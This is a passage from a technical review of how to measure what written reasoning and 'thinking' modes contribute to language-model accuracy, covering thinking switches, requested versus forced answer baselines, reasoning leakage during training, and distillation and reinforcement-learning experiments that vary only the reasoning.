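Effort settings control the amount of thinking less precisely than token limits do. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, effort also affects how many files Claude reads, how much it verifies, and how far it gets through a task before checking in with the user. This matters little when a model makes a single prediction from a prompt. But in a coding task, higher effort might help because the model ran more tests, even if its thinking was no better.

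Results at intermediate effort levels can also be noisy. On *HalluWorld*'s unanswerable questions about command logs, GPT-5.5 did worse at low, medium and extra-high effort than with no reasoning, but best at high effort, where it scored 84.3%. There are only about 105 such questions, so the standard error of each score is around 4 points, and noise of that size could easily make a real dose-response curve look this irregular.

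### What else the switch changes

A model with thinking switched off was still trained to think, and its developer may have put little work into its direct answers. If so, the comparison overstates the benefit of thinking relative to a good non-reasoning model. The hybrid Qwen3-4B may be an example, since with thinking off it scored far below its Instruct counterpart on competition mathematics. If the model continues to reason in its visible answer when thinking is off, the comparison understates the benefit.

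How researchers turn thinking off can also affect the results. Kou and colleagues usually used Qwen3's own switch, but also tried giving the model an empty thinking block and having it answer from there. With that baseline, the estimated effect on "some" in Qwen3-8B was −39.7 points instead of −28.2. The uncertainty is large, but two studies of the same weights could get different results just because they turned thinking off differently.

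Switching thinking on or off can also change the prompt. In letanloc's *Disable thinking for Gemma 4*, a thread on Google's developer forum, someone explains that users normally turn thinking on by adding a marker to the start of the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation. *SyntaxBench* lists differences in the chat template and output length among its limitations, and treats thinking as a switch that a user flips. But these differences confound an estimate of what the thinking text itself contributes.

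Sampling settings are another example. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from requests unless reasoning effort is "none". Madur reports that Anthropic's extended-thinking interface did not accept a temperature of 0. Liu and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever a model allowed it, so their Claude models probably ran at different temperatures with and without thinking. Madur avoided this problem for the Claude and OpenAI models by using each provider's default.

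Length limits can bias a comparison in either direction. For the questions about command logs, Liu and colleagues allowed thinking models 16,384 output tokens and the others 256, and they warn that the resulting gap is an upper bound on the difference in capability. Their study generally allowed 256 tokens for the answer and about 16,000 for thinking. This may partly explain why GPT-5.5's hallucination rate in chess was 48.3% with thinking off and 0.3% with it on, since a 256-token answer leaves little room to work through a position. Using the same limit for both modes can instead put thinking at a disadvantage. Anthropic explains that thinking counts toward the output limit in Claude Fable 5.2, so a request with a small limit can end before the model writes any answer.

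Switching thinking off in the settings does not always stop the model from thinking. Althoubi describes an earlier study in which a provider accepted the instruction to change thinking mode but ignored it, so the output was identical either way. *SyntaxBench* has a "non-thinking" configuration of DeepSeek-R1-32B in which the model still reasons, but its reasoning is not recorded. Researchers should therefore check that thinking tokens appear in one run and not in the other, and report how many there were.

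### Flagship models without an off switch

Documentation from late 2026 shows that many leading models can't run without thinking:

| Developer | No off setting | Thinking can be off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra |
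| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon | |

The entries for Anthropic's older models come from AWS. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google Cloud lists only low, medium and high thinking, and no Gemini 4 model has the "minimal" setting. Google Cloud also says that users can't turn thinking off in Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra without reasoning on its leaderboard, but OpenAI's lowest setting for that model is "low", so it is unclear what the entry measures.

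Madur chose Gemini 3 Flash because the flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not offer even a "minimal" thinking setting. Madur used minimal as the off state for Gemini 3 Flash, but points out that this compares minimal with low thinking, not off with on. That may be one reason only 1% of the model's verdicts changed.

Instructing a model to answer directly does not reliably turn thinking off. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 usually follows an instruction to answer without deliberating, but in the company's tests such an instruction did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

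Full on-off experiments are therefore mostly limited to open-weight models and older or smaller proprietary ones. The results may not apply to flagship models, especially if the benefit of thinking grows with a model's other abilities. In flagship models, researchers can compare low effort with maximum effort, but this measures the effect of more thinking, because the model may already be thinking at low effort.

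## Measurements of reasoning in models told not to reason

A model with thinking switched off may still reason in its visible answer, and measurements show that many models do. Suppose a model gets 50% of questions right without any written reasoning and 80% with it. If it reasons in half of its visible answers when thinking is off, and this works as well as thinking, it will score 65%, and thinking will seem to add 15 points instead of 30.

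The 15-point difference correctly measures the effect of turning thinking on, but it understates the effect of written reasoning. Because some models reason more than others with thinking off, the comparison can also make the wrong model appear to benefit most from written reasoning.

### How often models reason with thinking off

*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin et al., 2026) tested six models with thinking off, except for Gemini 3 Flash, which was set to "minimal". GPT-5.5 judged whether the text each model wrote before its final answer contained at least one step of inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. GPT-5.5 was not told which model had written the text or whether the answer was right. On a sample of these texts, its labels matched those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time on average. The table gives the percentage of answers with visible reasoning.

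| Type of question | Thinking off | Thinking off, and told to answer without any reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Multiple choice | 45.6 | 5.4 |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7 | 62.0 |

On the open-ended questions, the stricter instruction also lowered accuracy by about 15 points in the five models whose thinking can be turned off completely, which suggests that the visible reasoning had been helping.

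The format of a question can affect how often a model reasons with thinking turned off. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers in other formats and tested Qwen3-32B on them. With thinking off, the model reasoned visibly in 37% of its answers when asked whether a proposed answer was correct, 87% when choosing among options, and 90% when it had to produce the number itself. A study comparing thinking on and off could therefore find a smaller benefit on open-ended questions just because the model was already reasoning on them with thinking off.

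Wang and colleagues compared the lengths of answers from the hybrid Qwen3-4B and from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode. The table gives average tokens per answer.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, thinking on | Qwen3-4B, thinking off | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 4,384 | 1,583 | 703 |
| AIME24 | 16,466 | 12,506 | 1,729 |
| GPQA | 11,371 | 2,679 | 775 |

They also counted reflective words such as "wait" and "hmm". On AIME24, Qwen3-4B used 98 per answer with thinking on and 0.17 with thinking off, while the Instruct model used none. Qwen3-4B's answers with thinking off are much longer than the Instruct model's but contain hardly any more reflective words. Some of the extra length may come from other differences between the models, which belong to different generations and differ in size. Repetition can also lengthen answers. On a similar set of competition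 problems, Liu and Honavar classified about 8% of Qwen3-4B's answers with thinking off as repetitive loops.

Wang and colleagues' main experiment is a fairer comparison, because both versions of the model started from the same Instruct release and trained on the same data. Their design, Path-Lock Expert, gives every layer two copies of its feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. One copy handles thinking and the other direct answers, so training on long reasoning can't change the copy for direct answers. The two modes still share attention, which combines information across tokens.

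On AIME24 with thinking off, the new design reduced reflective words from 6.01 to 0.35 per answer and length from 8,665 to 4,101 tokens. Accuracy rose from 35.3% to 44.7% with thinking off and stayed about the same with thinking on (60.0% before and 61.3% after). The measured benefit of thinking therefore fell from about 25 percentage points to 17. Removing reasoning from the off mode would normally make the benefit look larger, but here the direct answers also became more accurate.

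An earlier paper, *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), reduced leakage by changing only the training data. One change that helped was taking the thinking and direct-answer examples from different questions. The full recipe shortened answers on MATH-500 with thinking off from 1,085 to 585 tokens while maintaining accuracy in both modes. How much a hybrid model reasons with thinking off therefore depends partly on training details that most developers don't publish.

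### Requested and forced baselines

Researchers usually get a direct answer by asking the model for one, which Ariel and colleagues call a requested baseline. The alternative is a forced baseline, where the researcher writes the start of the answer into the model's reply and cuts the model off a few words later. Ariel and colleagues listed 20 published comparisons between a direct answer and a technique such as chain-of-thought prompting. In 16 of them, nothing prevented the model from reasoning in its direct answer.

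To find out how much this matters, they tested 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters, with any built-in thinking mode turned off. Each model answered every question in three ways:

- The prompt told it to reason step by step.
- The prompt told it to give only its final answer, without any working (the requested baseline).
- The researchers opened an answer box in its reply, and it could add at most 16 tokens (the forced baseline).

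The questions came from MATH-500, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks), and the researchers averaged each model's results over 24 versions of the prompt.

In the requested baseline, the models wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of questions in each mathematics test and 32% in BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, this share ranged from 0% to 100% across models. A language model judge found a reasoning step in at most 1% of answers of 16 tokens or fewer, but in 63% of the longer ones on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question.

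The long answers were also more accurate than forced ones. On MATH-500, 38.0% of the long answers were correct, compared with 17.7% of the same models' forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% of their answers with step-by-step reasoning.

Ariel and colleagues then compared every pair of models to see which gained more from step-by-step reasoning. Switching from the requested to the forced baseline reversed the order of 21% of pairs on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Switching between two versions of the prompt under the same baseline reversed only 4% to 8%. Some reversals involve models with nearly equal gains, but on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs with gains more than 5 points apart under both baselines also reversed.

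Six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. The baselines gave conflicting results in 9 of the 45 comparisons among these models, although six models are too few for a precise estimate.

The requested baseline also depends on its exact wording. Rewording the sentence that asks for the final answer reversed 13% of GSM8K pairs, compared with 1% under the forced baseline. A third of the answers were still long even when the prompt said not to show any working under any circumstances.

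The choice of baseline can change conclusions about which models benefit from chain-of-thought. A common claim is that larger models benefit more. Ariel and colleagues tested this in eight series of models, each from one developer and in several sizes. On MATH-500, the claim held in seven series under the requested baseline but only four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series under the requested baseline and all eight under the forced one.

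On GSM8K, showing a model five solved examples lowered accuracy by an average of 5.7 points in the requested baseline but raised it by an average of 2.9 points in the forced one. The examples gave answers without working, and in the requested baseline they cut the share of long answers from 44% to 4%. They therefore removed reasoning that had been helping in that baseline.

These results mostly concern prompted reasoning, but the same problem affects thinking switches. Eight of the models, seven of them from Qwen, also ran with built-in thinking on:

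| Test | Forced, thinking off | Requested, thinking off | Thinking on | Gain over forced | Gain over requested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 43.1 | 56.6 | 84.6 | 41.5 | 28.0 |
| MATH-500 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 85.5 | 45.9 | 32.2 |

On GSM8K, changing the baseline reversed 11 of the 28 pairs. Both columns of gains somewhat understate the benefit of thinking, because 11% to 13% of the thinking outputs hit the length limit and were counted as wrong.

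### Correcting for reasoning in the baseline

Ariel and colleagues also derive a simple relation between the two gains. Let C be a model's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning, F its accuracy with forced answers, and Q its accuracy with requested answers. Let w be the share of requested answers that contain reasoning. Suppose these answers are as accurate as step-by-step ones, and the rest are as accurate as forced ones. Then

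Q = wC + (1 − w)F.

Subtracting both sides from C gives

C − Q = (1 − w)(C − F).

The gain over the requested baseline is therefore the gain over the forced baseline multiplied by 1 − w. A model that gains 40 points over its forced baseline but reasons in 70% of its requested answers (w = 0.7) gains only 12 points over its requested baseline. A model that never reasons unless told to, and gains 20 points over either baseline, ranks below the first model when the forced baseline is used and above it when the requested baseline is used.

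In practice, w is the share of requested answers longer than 16 tokens, which researchers can count without knowing the correct answers.

The best example is Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model from Alibaba that Ariel and colleagues ran with thinking off. On the 398 MATH-500 questions with numerical answers, 79% of its requested answers were long. Step-by-step reasoning added 16.0 points to its forced accuracy. Multiplying this by the 21% of requested answers that were not long predicts a gain of 3.4 points over the requested baseline. The measured gain was 2.7 points (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9). The model was already reasoning in most of its "direct" answers, so the measured gain alone could wrongly suggest that it hardly needs written reasoning.

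A smaller run, with 100 questions per test, gives a wider check:

| Test | Long requested answers | Gain over forced | Predicted gain over requested | Measured gain over requested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 76% | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH-500 | 76% | 15.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 16.2 | 9.9 | 8.0 |

The correction probably works so well here because Qwen4-Max's long answers contained reasoning. The judge found a reasoning step in all 80 it read from the two mathematics tests. Many long answers from the 29 smaller models contained none. If long answers close only a fraction k of the gap between F and C, the factor becomes 1 − kw. The MATH-500 accuracies above give k = (38.0 − 17.7)/(46.9 − 17.7) = 0.70. With w = 0.43, the requested baseline would then preserve about 70% of the forced-baseline gain, rather than 57%.

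The derivation also assumes that reasoning helps equally on the questions a model answers briefly and those it answers at length. This isn't quite true either, since the models wrote long answers more often on harder questions.

Even so, the correction removed most of the disagreement on MATH-500. The forced-baseline and requested-baseline gains ordered 84 of the 406 pairs differently, and the correction reduced that number to 24. On GSM8K, the number fell from 83 to 48.

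The correction failed on HotpotQA, where models answer questions by combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Many correct answers are long names, so a long answer is not a sign of reasoning. Only 20% of answers over 16 tokens contained a reasoning step, and a 64-token cutoff missed most of the answers that did. Reasoning also raised scores by a median of only 0.7 points, so small differences of any kind could reorder the models.

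### Side effects of forcing an answer

Forcing an answer leaves almost no room for written reasoning, but starting a model's reply can also change its behavior in other ways. When asked for a direct answer, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote long answers to only 4% of MATH-500 questions, so its two baselines should have been almost equal. But it scored 36.2% with requested answers and 50.7% with forced ones, even when the scoring accepted correct answers in the wrong format. Opening the answer box somehow improved its direct answers. For this model, the forced baseline makes the gain from reasoning look about 14 points smaller, and the correction can't fix that because w is close to zero.

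Lei and colleagues forced four models to answer by opening an answer box for them, but did not cut the replies short. Accuracy on open-ended mathematics fell from 83.8% with thinking off to 32.8%. Much of this 51-point drop probably comes from the missing reasoning, but it also includes format problems. Only the first box counted, and some models left it empty, reasoned inside it, or corrected themselves afterwards.

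Neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning, and the better choice depends on how people will use the model. Ariel and colleagues considered a team that can use step-by-step reasoning for only a third of its models and will ask the others for direct answers. Choosing that third by forced-baseline gains on MATH-500 lost 13.1 points per chosen model compared with choosing by requested-baseline gains. For a team that forces direct answers, choosing by requested-baseline gains instead lost 2 to 3 points on the three main tests. Someone measuring what written reasoning contributes should prefer the forced baseline, after checking that short requested answers are about as accurate as forced ones.

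### Thinking leakage during training

Training a hybrid model further with thinking off can also make it reason more in that mode. Liu and Honavar tested the original Qwen3-8B on 120 competition mathematics problems, where it scored 55.7% with thinking on and 17.8% with thinking off, a gap of 37.9 points. After reinforcement learning with thinking off, it scored 47.2% in that mode, 8.5 points below the original thinking-on score, but its off-mode answers had grown from about 4,300 to 9,300 tokens.

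Liu and Honavar use the term thinking leakage for gains in the off mode that come from reasoning behavior the model already had in its thinking mode. To measure it, they start from a causal diagram of the question, the model's weights, its engagement and its accuracy. Engagement is how closely the model's internal state resembles its state when thinking. The question and the weights each affect accuracy both directly and through engagement. Training changes the weights, so it can raise accuracy either directly or by increasing engagement.

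They measured engagement from the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. At layer 20, they averaged the original model's activations over its answers with thinking on, and did the same with thinking off. The difference between the two averages is a vector v:

v = (average with thinking on) − (average with thinking off).

Engagement is the position along this direction, with the original off mode at 0 and the original thinking mode at 1. In Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning moved the average off-mode state by about two-thirds of the distance between the modes, almost directly toward the thinking state. The thinking state moved by a tenth of that distance.

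A correlation between engagement and accuracy would not establish that one causes the other, so Liu and Honavar changed engagement directly. To steer a model toward thinking, they added a multiple of v to its activations at every token it generated. To steer it away, they subtracted v multiplied by d, where d is how far training had moved that model along the line. Together with the two ordinary results, this gives four outcomes. For Qwen3-8B after 500 steps of reinforcement learning, they are:

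| Weights | Engagement | Accuracy | How obtained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original | 17.8% | Measured |
| Original | Raised to the trained level | 27.3% | Steering toward thinking |
| Trained | Lowered to the original level | 34.9% | Steering away from thinking |
| Trained | Trained | 47.2% | Measured |

Liu and Honavar estimated the 27.3% by interpolating between runs at fixed steering strengths.

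Training raised accuracy by 29.4 points. Returning the trained model to its original level of engagement removed 12.3 of those points (42%) and left 17.1. Raising the original model's engagement to the trained level added 9.5 points, or 32% of the gain. The shares differ because the same shift in engagement has a larger effect with the trained weights than with the original ones.

The share ranged from 42% to 79% when calculated from the trained models, across the nine checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) that had improved and moved toward thinking. The published figures give a range of 28% to 73% when the calculation starts from the original models instead. The 79% came from a version of Qwen3-8B that learned from its own outputs and gained only 15.3 points. Engagement accounted for 12.1 of those points, about as many as in the table's example, but training improved little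 else.

Stronger steering had larger effects. Adding twice the full difference v raised the original Qwen3-8B to 45.1%, nearly as high as the trained model. A shift along the line can therefore produce a gain of that size, but this shift was roughly three times as large as the one training had caused.

Several checks support a causal interpretation. Training had moved two versions of MiniCPM4.1-8B, another hybrid model, away from thinking and lowered their accuracy. Undoing that shift raised the accuracy of each by 1.7 points, which would be surprising if the intervention simply damaged models. In the best MiniCPM checkpoint, removing a shift along a different meaningful direction did not reduce accuracy. The same check provides little evidence about the Qwen models, because training had barely moved them along that direction.

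The method still depends on assumptions that can only be partly tested. One is that a single direction at one layer captures the relevant behavior. Removing the entire shift in activations, not just the part along v, lowered the trained Qwen3-8B's score only a little further, from 34.9% to 32.5%, so v seems to capture most of what matters in that layer.

Another assumption is that steering changes only engagement, but steering away from thinking also made models repeat themselves more. It lowered the accuracy of the original Qwen3-8B from 17.8% to 11.1%, even though that model had no training gain to lose. Repetition alone doesn't explain the results, since 91% of the accuracy loss remained among answers that ended normally. Some leakage may not lie along v, so the gain that remains after steering isn't necessarily new ability.

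Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion with a different intervention. They also trained Qwen3-8B with thinking off, which raised its accuracy on 90 competition problems from 18.9% to 41.1%. While the trained model generated its answers, they replaced its activations along eight dimensions, chosen to separate the two modes, with those of the original model reading the same text. They did this at every layer but the last. Accuracy fell to 24.4%, removing 75% of the gain. The opposite replacement raised the original model's accuracy to 30.0%, reproducing half of the gain. Using eight dimensions chosen for their high variance instead removed 22% of the gain in the trained model and reproduced 25% of it in the original.

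When Zhu and colleagues replaced only one dimension, the average difference between the modes, they removed 22% of the gain. Liu and Honavar removed 42% and 49% with a single direction in two checkpoints of the same model, also trained by reinforcement learning. The studies differ in their training, test problems and way of intervening. Zhu and colleagues also sampled only two answers per problem, so each of their accuracies has a standard error of at least 3 points. Both studies find substantial leakage, but the percentage depends on the method.

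Zhu and colleagues also suggest that rewarding only correct answers in training would reinforce thinking because, among the model's answers to the same question, correct ones were slightly more thinking-like than wrong ones. Qwen3's off mode may be easy to undo because it is an empty thinking block in the prompt, much like the NoThinking prompt that researchers use on other reasoning models. Zhu and colleagues tested the block's effect through the model's attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text. When they prevented the 5% of heads most focused on the block from using it, the original model's next-token predictions moved about three-quarters of the way to those of thinking mode.

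The evidence for leakage during training comes from a narrow set of cases. Liu and Honavar tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and MiniCPM4.1-8B, and Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters. Both studies used only competition mathematics, where long reasoning helps a lot. Leakage could account for a smaller share of the gains on tasks where thinking adds little. These interventions require access to a model's activations, so nobody outside the companies can run them on proprietary flagship models.

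## Training experiments that vary only the reasoning in the data

To measure the effect of reasoning training, researchers need two training runs from the same base model. Sibling pairs come from two such runs, but the runs usually differ in more than the reasoning. Researchers who do the training themselves can instead train two copies of a base model on the same questions, with a different kind of answer for each copy.

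The two copies start with identical weights, so there is no selection term, and a developer's plans don't affect which copy learns to reason. Even a single pair of copies is informative, whereas a medical trial needs many patients because no two are alike. The remaining chance variation comes from training, for example from the order of the examples. Researchers can average it out by repeating the runs with different random seeds.

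### One teacher, two kinds of answers

*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025), the current version of *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, reports the largest experiment of this kind. The teacher, the hybrid model Qwen3-235B-A22B, answered about 1.6 million questions both with and without reasoning. About 1.3 million of the questions came from a general instruction dataset and 300,000 from a mathematical one. The students were Qwen2.5 base models in five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Direct-answer students trained on the teacher's direct answers to these questions, and reasoning students trained on its reasoning and the answers that followed.

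The main tests are 12 benchmarks, three in each of four groups. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each final answer was correct. The table gives accuracy in percent after training on the general questions, first for the direct-answer student and then for the reasoning student.

| Tests | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, open-ended | 17.7 → 22.4 | 24.1 → 43.7 | 39.9 → 55.4 | 45.0 → 66.3 | 53.6 → 74.7 |
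| Mathematics, multiple choice | 28.6 → 29.9 | 41.2 → 56.1 | 60.3 → 70.9 | 63.9 → 85.7 | 76.2 → 90.9 |
| General, open-ended | 24.9 → 41.3 | 37.0 → 60.5 | 52.2 → 64.7 | 56.4 → 70.4 | 66.1 → 74.2 |
| General, multiple choice | 49.6 → 43.5 | 65.2 → 65.0 | 72.0 → 75.6 | 79.1 → 84.2 | 82.3 → 90.4 |

Reasoning helped in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The 3B reasoning student scored slightly higher than the 14B direct-answer student on open-ended mathematics (55.4 against 53.6) and nearly as high on open-ended general tasks (64.7 against 66.1). It scored 5 to 7 points lower on the two multiple-choice groups.

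Reasoning helped least on general multiple choice, where it lowered the smallest student's score and made no difference at 1.5B. At 14B, however, it raised the score by 8.1 points, as much as on open-ended general tasks, which cut the error rate from 17.7% to 9.6%. The weak gains in this group therefore come partly from small models reasoning badly and partly from high starting scores that leave little room for improvement.

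Boizard and colleagues report the same main findings with a different teacher, Nemotron-Super-49B, and students from Google's Gemma 3 family.

### The same students with different questions

The researchers also trained students on the mathematical questions alone. These are the results for the 7B students on the two open-ended groups:

| Tests | Training questions | Direct answers | Reasoning | Difference |
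| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | General | 45.0 | 66.3 | 21.3 |
| Mathematics | Mathematical | 59.6 | 73.6 | 14.0 |
| General | General | 56.4 | 70.4 | 14.0 |
| General | Mathematical | 66.5 | 60.4 | −6.1 |

This table shows how much comparing a sibling pair could mislead. Suppose a developer had trained its instruct model on the general questions and its reasoning model on the mathematical ones. The gap on mathematics would be 73.6 − 45.0 = 28.6 points, although reasoning adds only 14 or 21 points when both students learn from the same questions. On general tasks, the gap would be 4 points, which isn't close to either matched difference.

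Even with the same teacher and student, the effect of reasoning training also depends on the questions in the training data. After training on mathematical questions, the reasoning students scored lower than the direct-answer students on open-ended general tasks at every size, by 23.6 points at 0.5B and 1.6 points at 14B.

More surprisingly, direct-answer students of all five sizes did better on open-ended general tasks after mathematical training than after general training. Perhaps the teacher's direct answers to mathematical questions helped because they still show working. Two published samples include steps and run to 1,417 and 2,806 characters, compared with 11,225 and 26,747 for the versions with thinking. Training on the general questions produced a fairly weak direct-answer baseline. The result for the 3B student depends on that weak baseline, since the 14B direct-answer student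 trained on mathematics scored 66.3 on open-ended mathematics, well above either 3B reasoning student.

### Differences that remain

Boizard and colleagues describe the format of the answers as the only variable. Their design comes much closer to this than any sibling pair does, but changing the format also changes several other things.

The most obvious confound is length. The reasoning answers were 5 to 20 times as long as the direct ones, so the reasoning students saw far more text in training, even though both groups saw the same number of examples. A useful further control would be to give a direct-answer student extra questions until the token counts matched. There is some evidence that the amount of text isn't the whole explanation. When only the last 25% of the training examples contained reasoning, students still got most of the benefit on open-ended mathematics. If reasoning answers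 are ten times as long as direct ones, that mixture has about a third as many tokens as a full set of reasoning answers (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.25, against 10).

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also differed. The researchers tuned it separately for each student and format, and the rates they selected for the reasoning students were 1.4 to 3 times as high as those for the direct-answer students. Separate tuning is fairer than using one rate for both formats. But the rate selected for the 14B direct-answer student was the lowest they tried, so a lower one might have improved that baseline.

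Although both sets of answers come from the same teacher weights, the answers produced with reasoning are probably more accurate, as they were for the smaller hybrid Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics. If so, the reasoning students learned from better answers as well as from the reasoning. Keeping only the questions on which the teacher's two answers agree would remove this difference, but it would also drop many of the hardest questions.

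The choice of teacher also affects the results. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers with many students and found that stronger teachers don't reliably produce better students. Teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often produced weaker students than QwQ-32B did. The gains in the first table therefore reflect learning from one particular teacher's thinking.

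Chance differences between training runs matter more for gains of one or two points than for gains of 15 or 20. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) trained each of four student models with five random seeds. Fine-tuning on reasoning matched or beat fine-tuning on labels alone at judging how persuasive images are.

The contrast also combines the effect of training on reasoning with the effect of reasoning at test time, since the students trained on reasoning also reason when tested. It estimates something close to Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), and separating the two effects requires a crossed design. In a variant of the experiment, the researchers shuffled direct and reasoning examples together. When reasoning made up 25% to 50% of the mix, students improved substantially on mathematics while their answers stayed short, which suggests that learning from written reasoning can improve a model's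 short answers. With more than 50% reasoning, the students switched to reasoning at length.

Finally, these students all learned by imitation, and reinforcement learning may have a different effect. Boizard and colleagues cite results from two companies that tried both on small models. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 71.55 across benchmarks, compared with 58.45 for its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning alone. Mistral's figures were much closer, at 60.71 and 58.91.

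### How much reflection the examples contain

Researchers can also vary the reasoning while holding the amount of text constant. A model often reaches an answer in its thinking and then continues to check it or try other methods. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calls this later part reflection and tests what it contributes to training.

The researchers began with reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B had written for mathematics problems. They kept only traces that led to a correct final answer and contained the correct answer more than six times. They cut each trace off after its first candidate answer, after its second, and so on up to the sixth, then closed the thinking and had the original model write the final answer. This produced six datasets from the same pool of problems with different amounts of reflection. To equalize the amount of training text, they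 reduced each dataset to 28 million tokens, which left 6,754 problems in the dataset with the least reflection and 3,405 in the one with the most.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct both did better after training on more reflection, even though their training data covered half as many problems. With examples from Qwen3-8B, the models trained on the most reflection scored an average of 4.05 points higher than those trained on the least. Kang and colleagues then located the first candidate answer in each of the trained models' responses. Training on the most reflection made this first answer correct 3.75 points more often, while the reflection after it contributed only 0.3 points of the improvement. The models generated 5,636 more tokens of reflection per response, but the number of tokens they used to reach their first answer was about the same.

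Most of the benefit therefore came from better reasoning before the first answer, and longer thinking at that stage can't explain the improvement. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflection shows a model several ways to solve the same problem. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it against other explanations, such as the model learning more from seeing a correct result confirmed.

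The researchers tested whether models learn to correct themselves from examples of successful correction. They used 6,000 problems, each with two correct solutions by Qwen3-8B, one that recovered from a wrong answer and one that was right from the start. They varied the share of recovering solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%. Accuracy showed no trend, staying between 25.6% and 27.3% for Llama and between 43.1% and 44.8% for Qwen. The models didn't become more likely to replace a wrong answer with a right one either.

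Kang and colleagues found a similar result when they compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in a 7B model and 4.6 points in a 32B model, while the contribution of reflection rose by 0.1 and 0.3 points. Visible self-correction, the most striking difference between reasoning models and others, seems to account for little of the accuracy that training adds in mathematics. The models still produce thousands of tokens of thinking before the first answer, so these results don't mean that they could do without that thinking.

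### Reinforcement learning with and without reasoning

In the matching experiment for reinforcement learning, researchers reward two copies of a model for correct answers to the same problems but let only one copy reason before answering. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, using the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-3B on puzzles and problems from the ReasoningGym collection.

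They also measured whether the answers depended on the reasoning. Suppose a model writes T tokens of reasoning and then gives an answer. Let p_k be the probability that it would give the same answer if the researchers stopped its reasoning after k tokens, and p_T the probability after all of it. The causal importance of the reasoning is

CIR = (1/T) × Σ D(p_k, p_T),

where the sum runs over k from 1 to T and D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A CIR near zero means that the model had practically settled on its answer before it began to reason. A second measure, sufficiency, is how often another model, GPT-4o-mini, reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together, after the researchers remove the answer from the text.

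Across 40 tasks, reinforcement learning lowered causal importance on 19 and sufficiency on 17, and 18 tasks ended with a CIR below 0.1. On the tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the model trained to answer directly did about as well as or better than the one trained to reason. On a matrix-manipulation task, for example, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to vague plans. Anyone who saw only the reasoning model's scores before and after training would probably attribute the improvement to its reasoning, although the same rewards produced the same improvement without it.

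Causal importance and sufficiency rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On geometry problems, for instance, the trained model wrote out slopes and intersections and used them. The comparison with direct training covers only one small model. It also can't be used to predict which new tasks will need reasoning, because the researchers grouped the tasks by how the reasoning turned out.

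*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) compares models trained to reason with one trained to answer directly, and which scores higher depends on how the reasoning was trained. The task is to predict which of two research ideas will do better on a given benchmark. A prediction counts as correct only if the model picks the right idea in both orders of presentation, so guessing scores about 25%. All the versions below started from Qwen3-8B. The direct-answer version learned from the correct labels alone. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are reinforcement learning methods, and some versions first learned from written explanations.

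| Version | Main test (869 pairs) | Other fields (705 pairs) | Independent test (1,750 pairs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answers | 77.10 | 45.67 | 63.43 |
| DAPO alone | 72.73 | 45.96 | 65.94 |
| Explanations from papers, then DAPO | 71.35 | 48.37 | 61.83 |
| Explanations by GPT-5, then DAPO | 68.93 | 41.10 | 56.46 |
| Explanations from papers, then Dr. GRPO | 71.35 | 49.08 | 67.49 |

On the main test, the direct-answer version beat every reasoning version. On the independent test, built by another research group, two reasoning versions beat the direct-answer version and two did worse. Each score on that test has a standard error of a little over 1 point, so the range from 56.46% to 67.49% is much too wide to be sampling noise.

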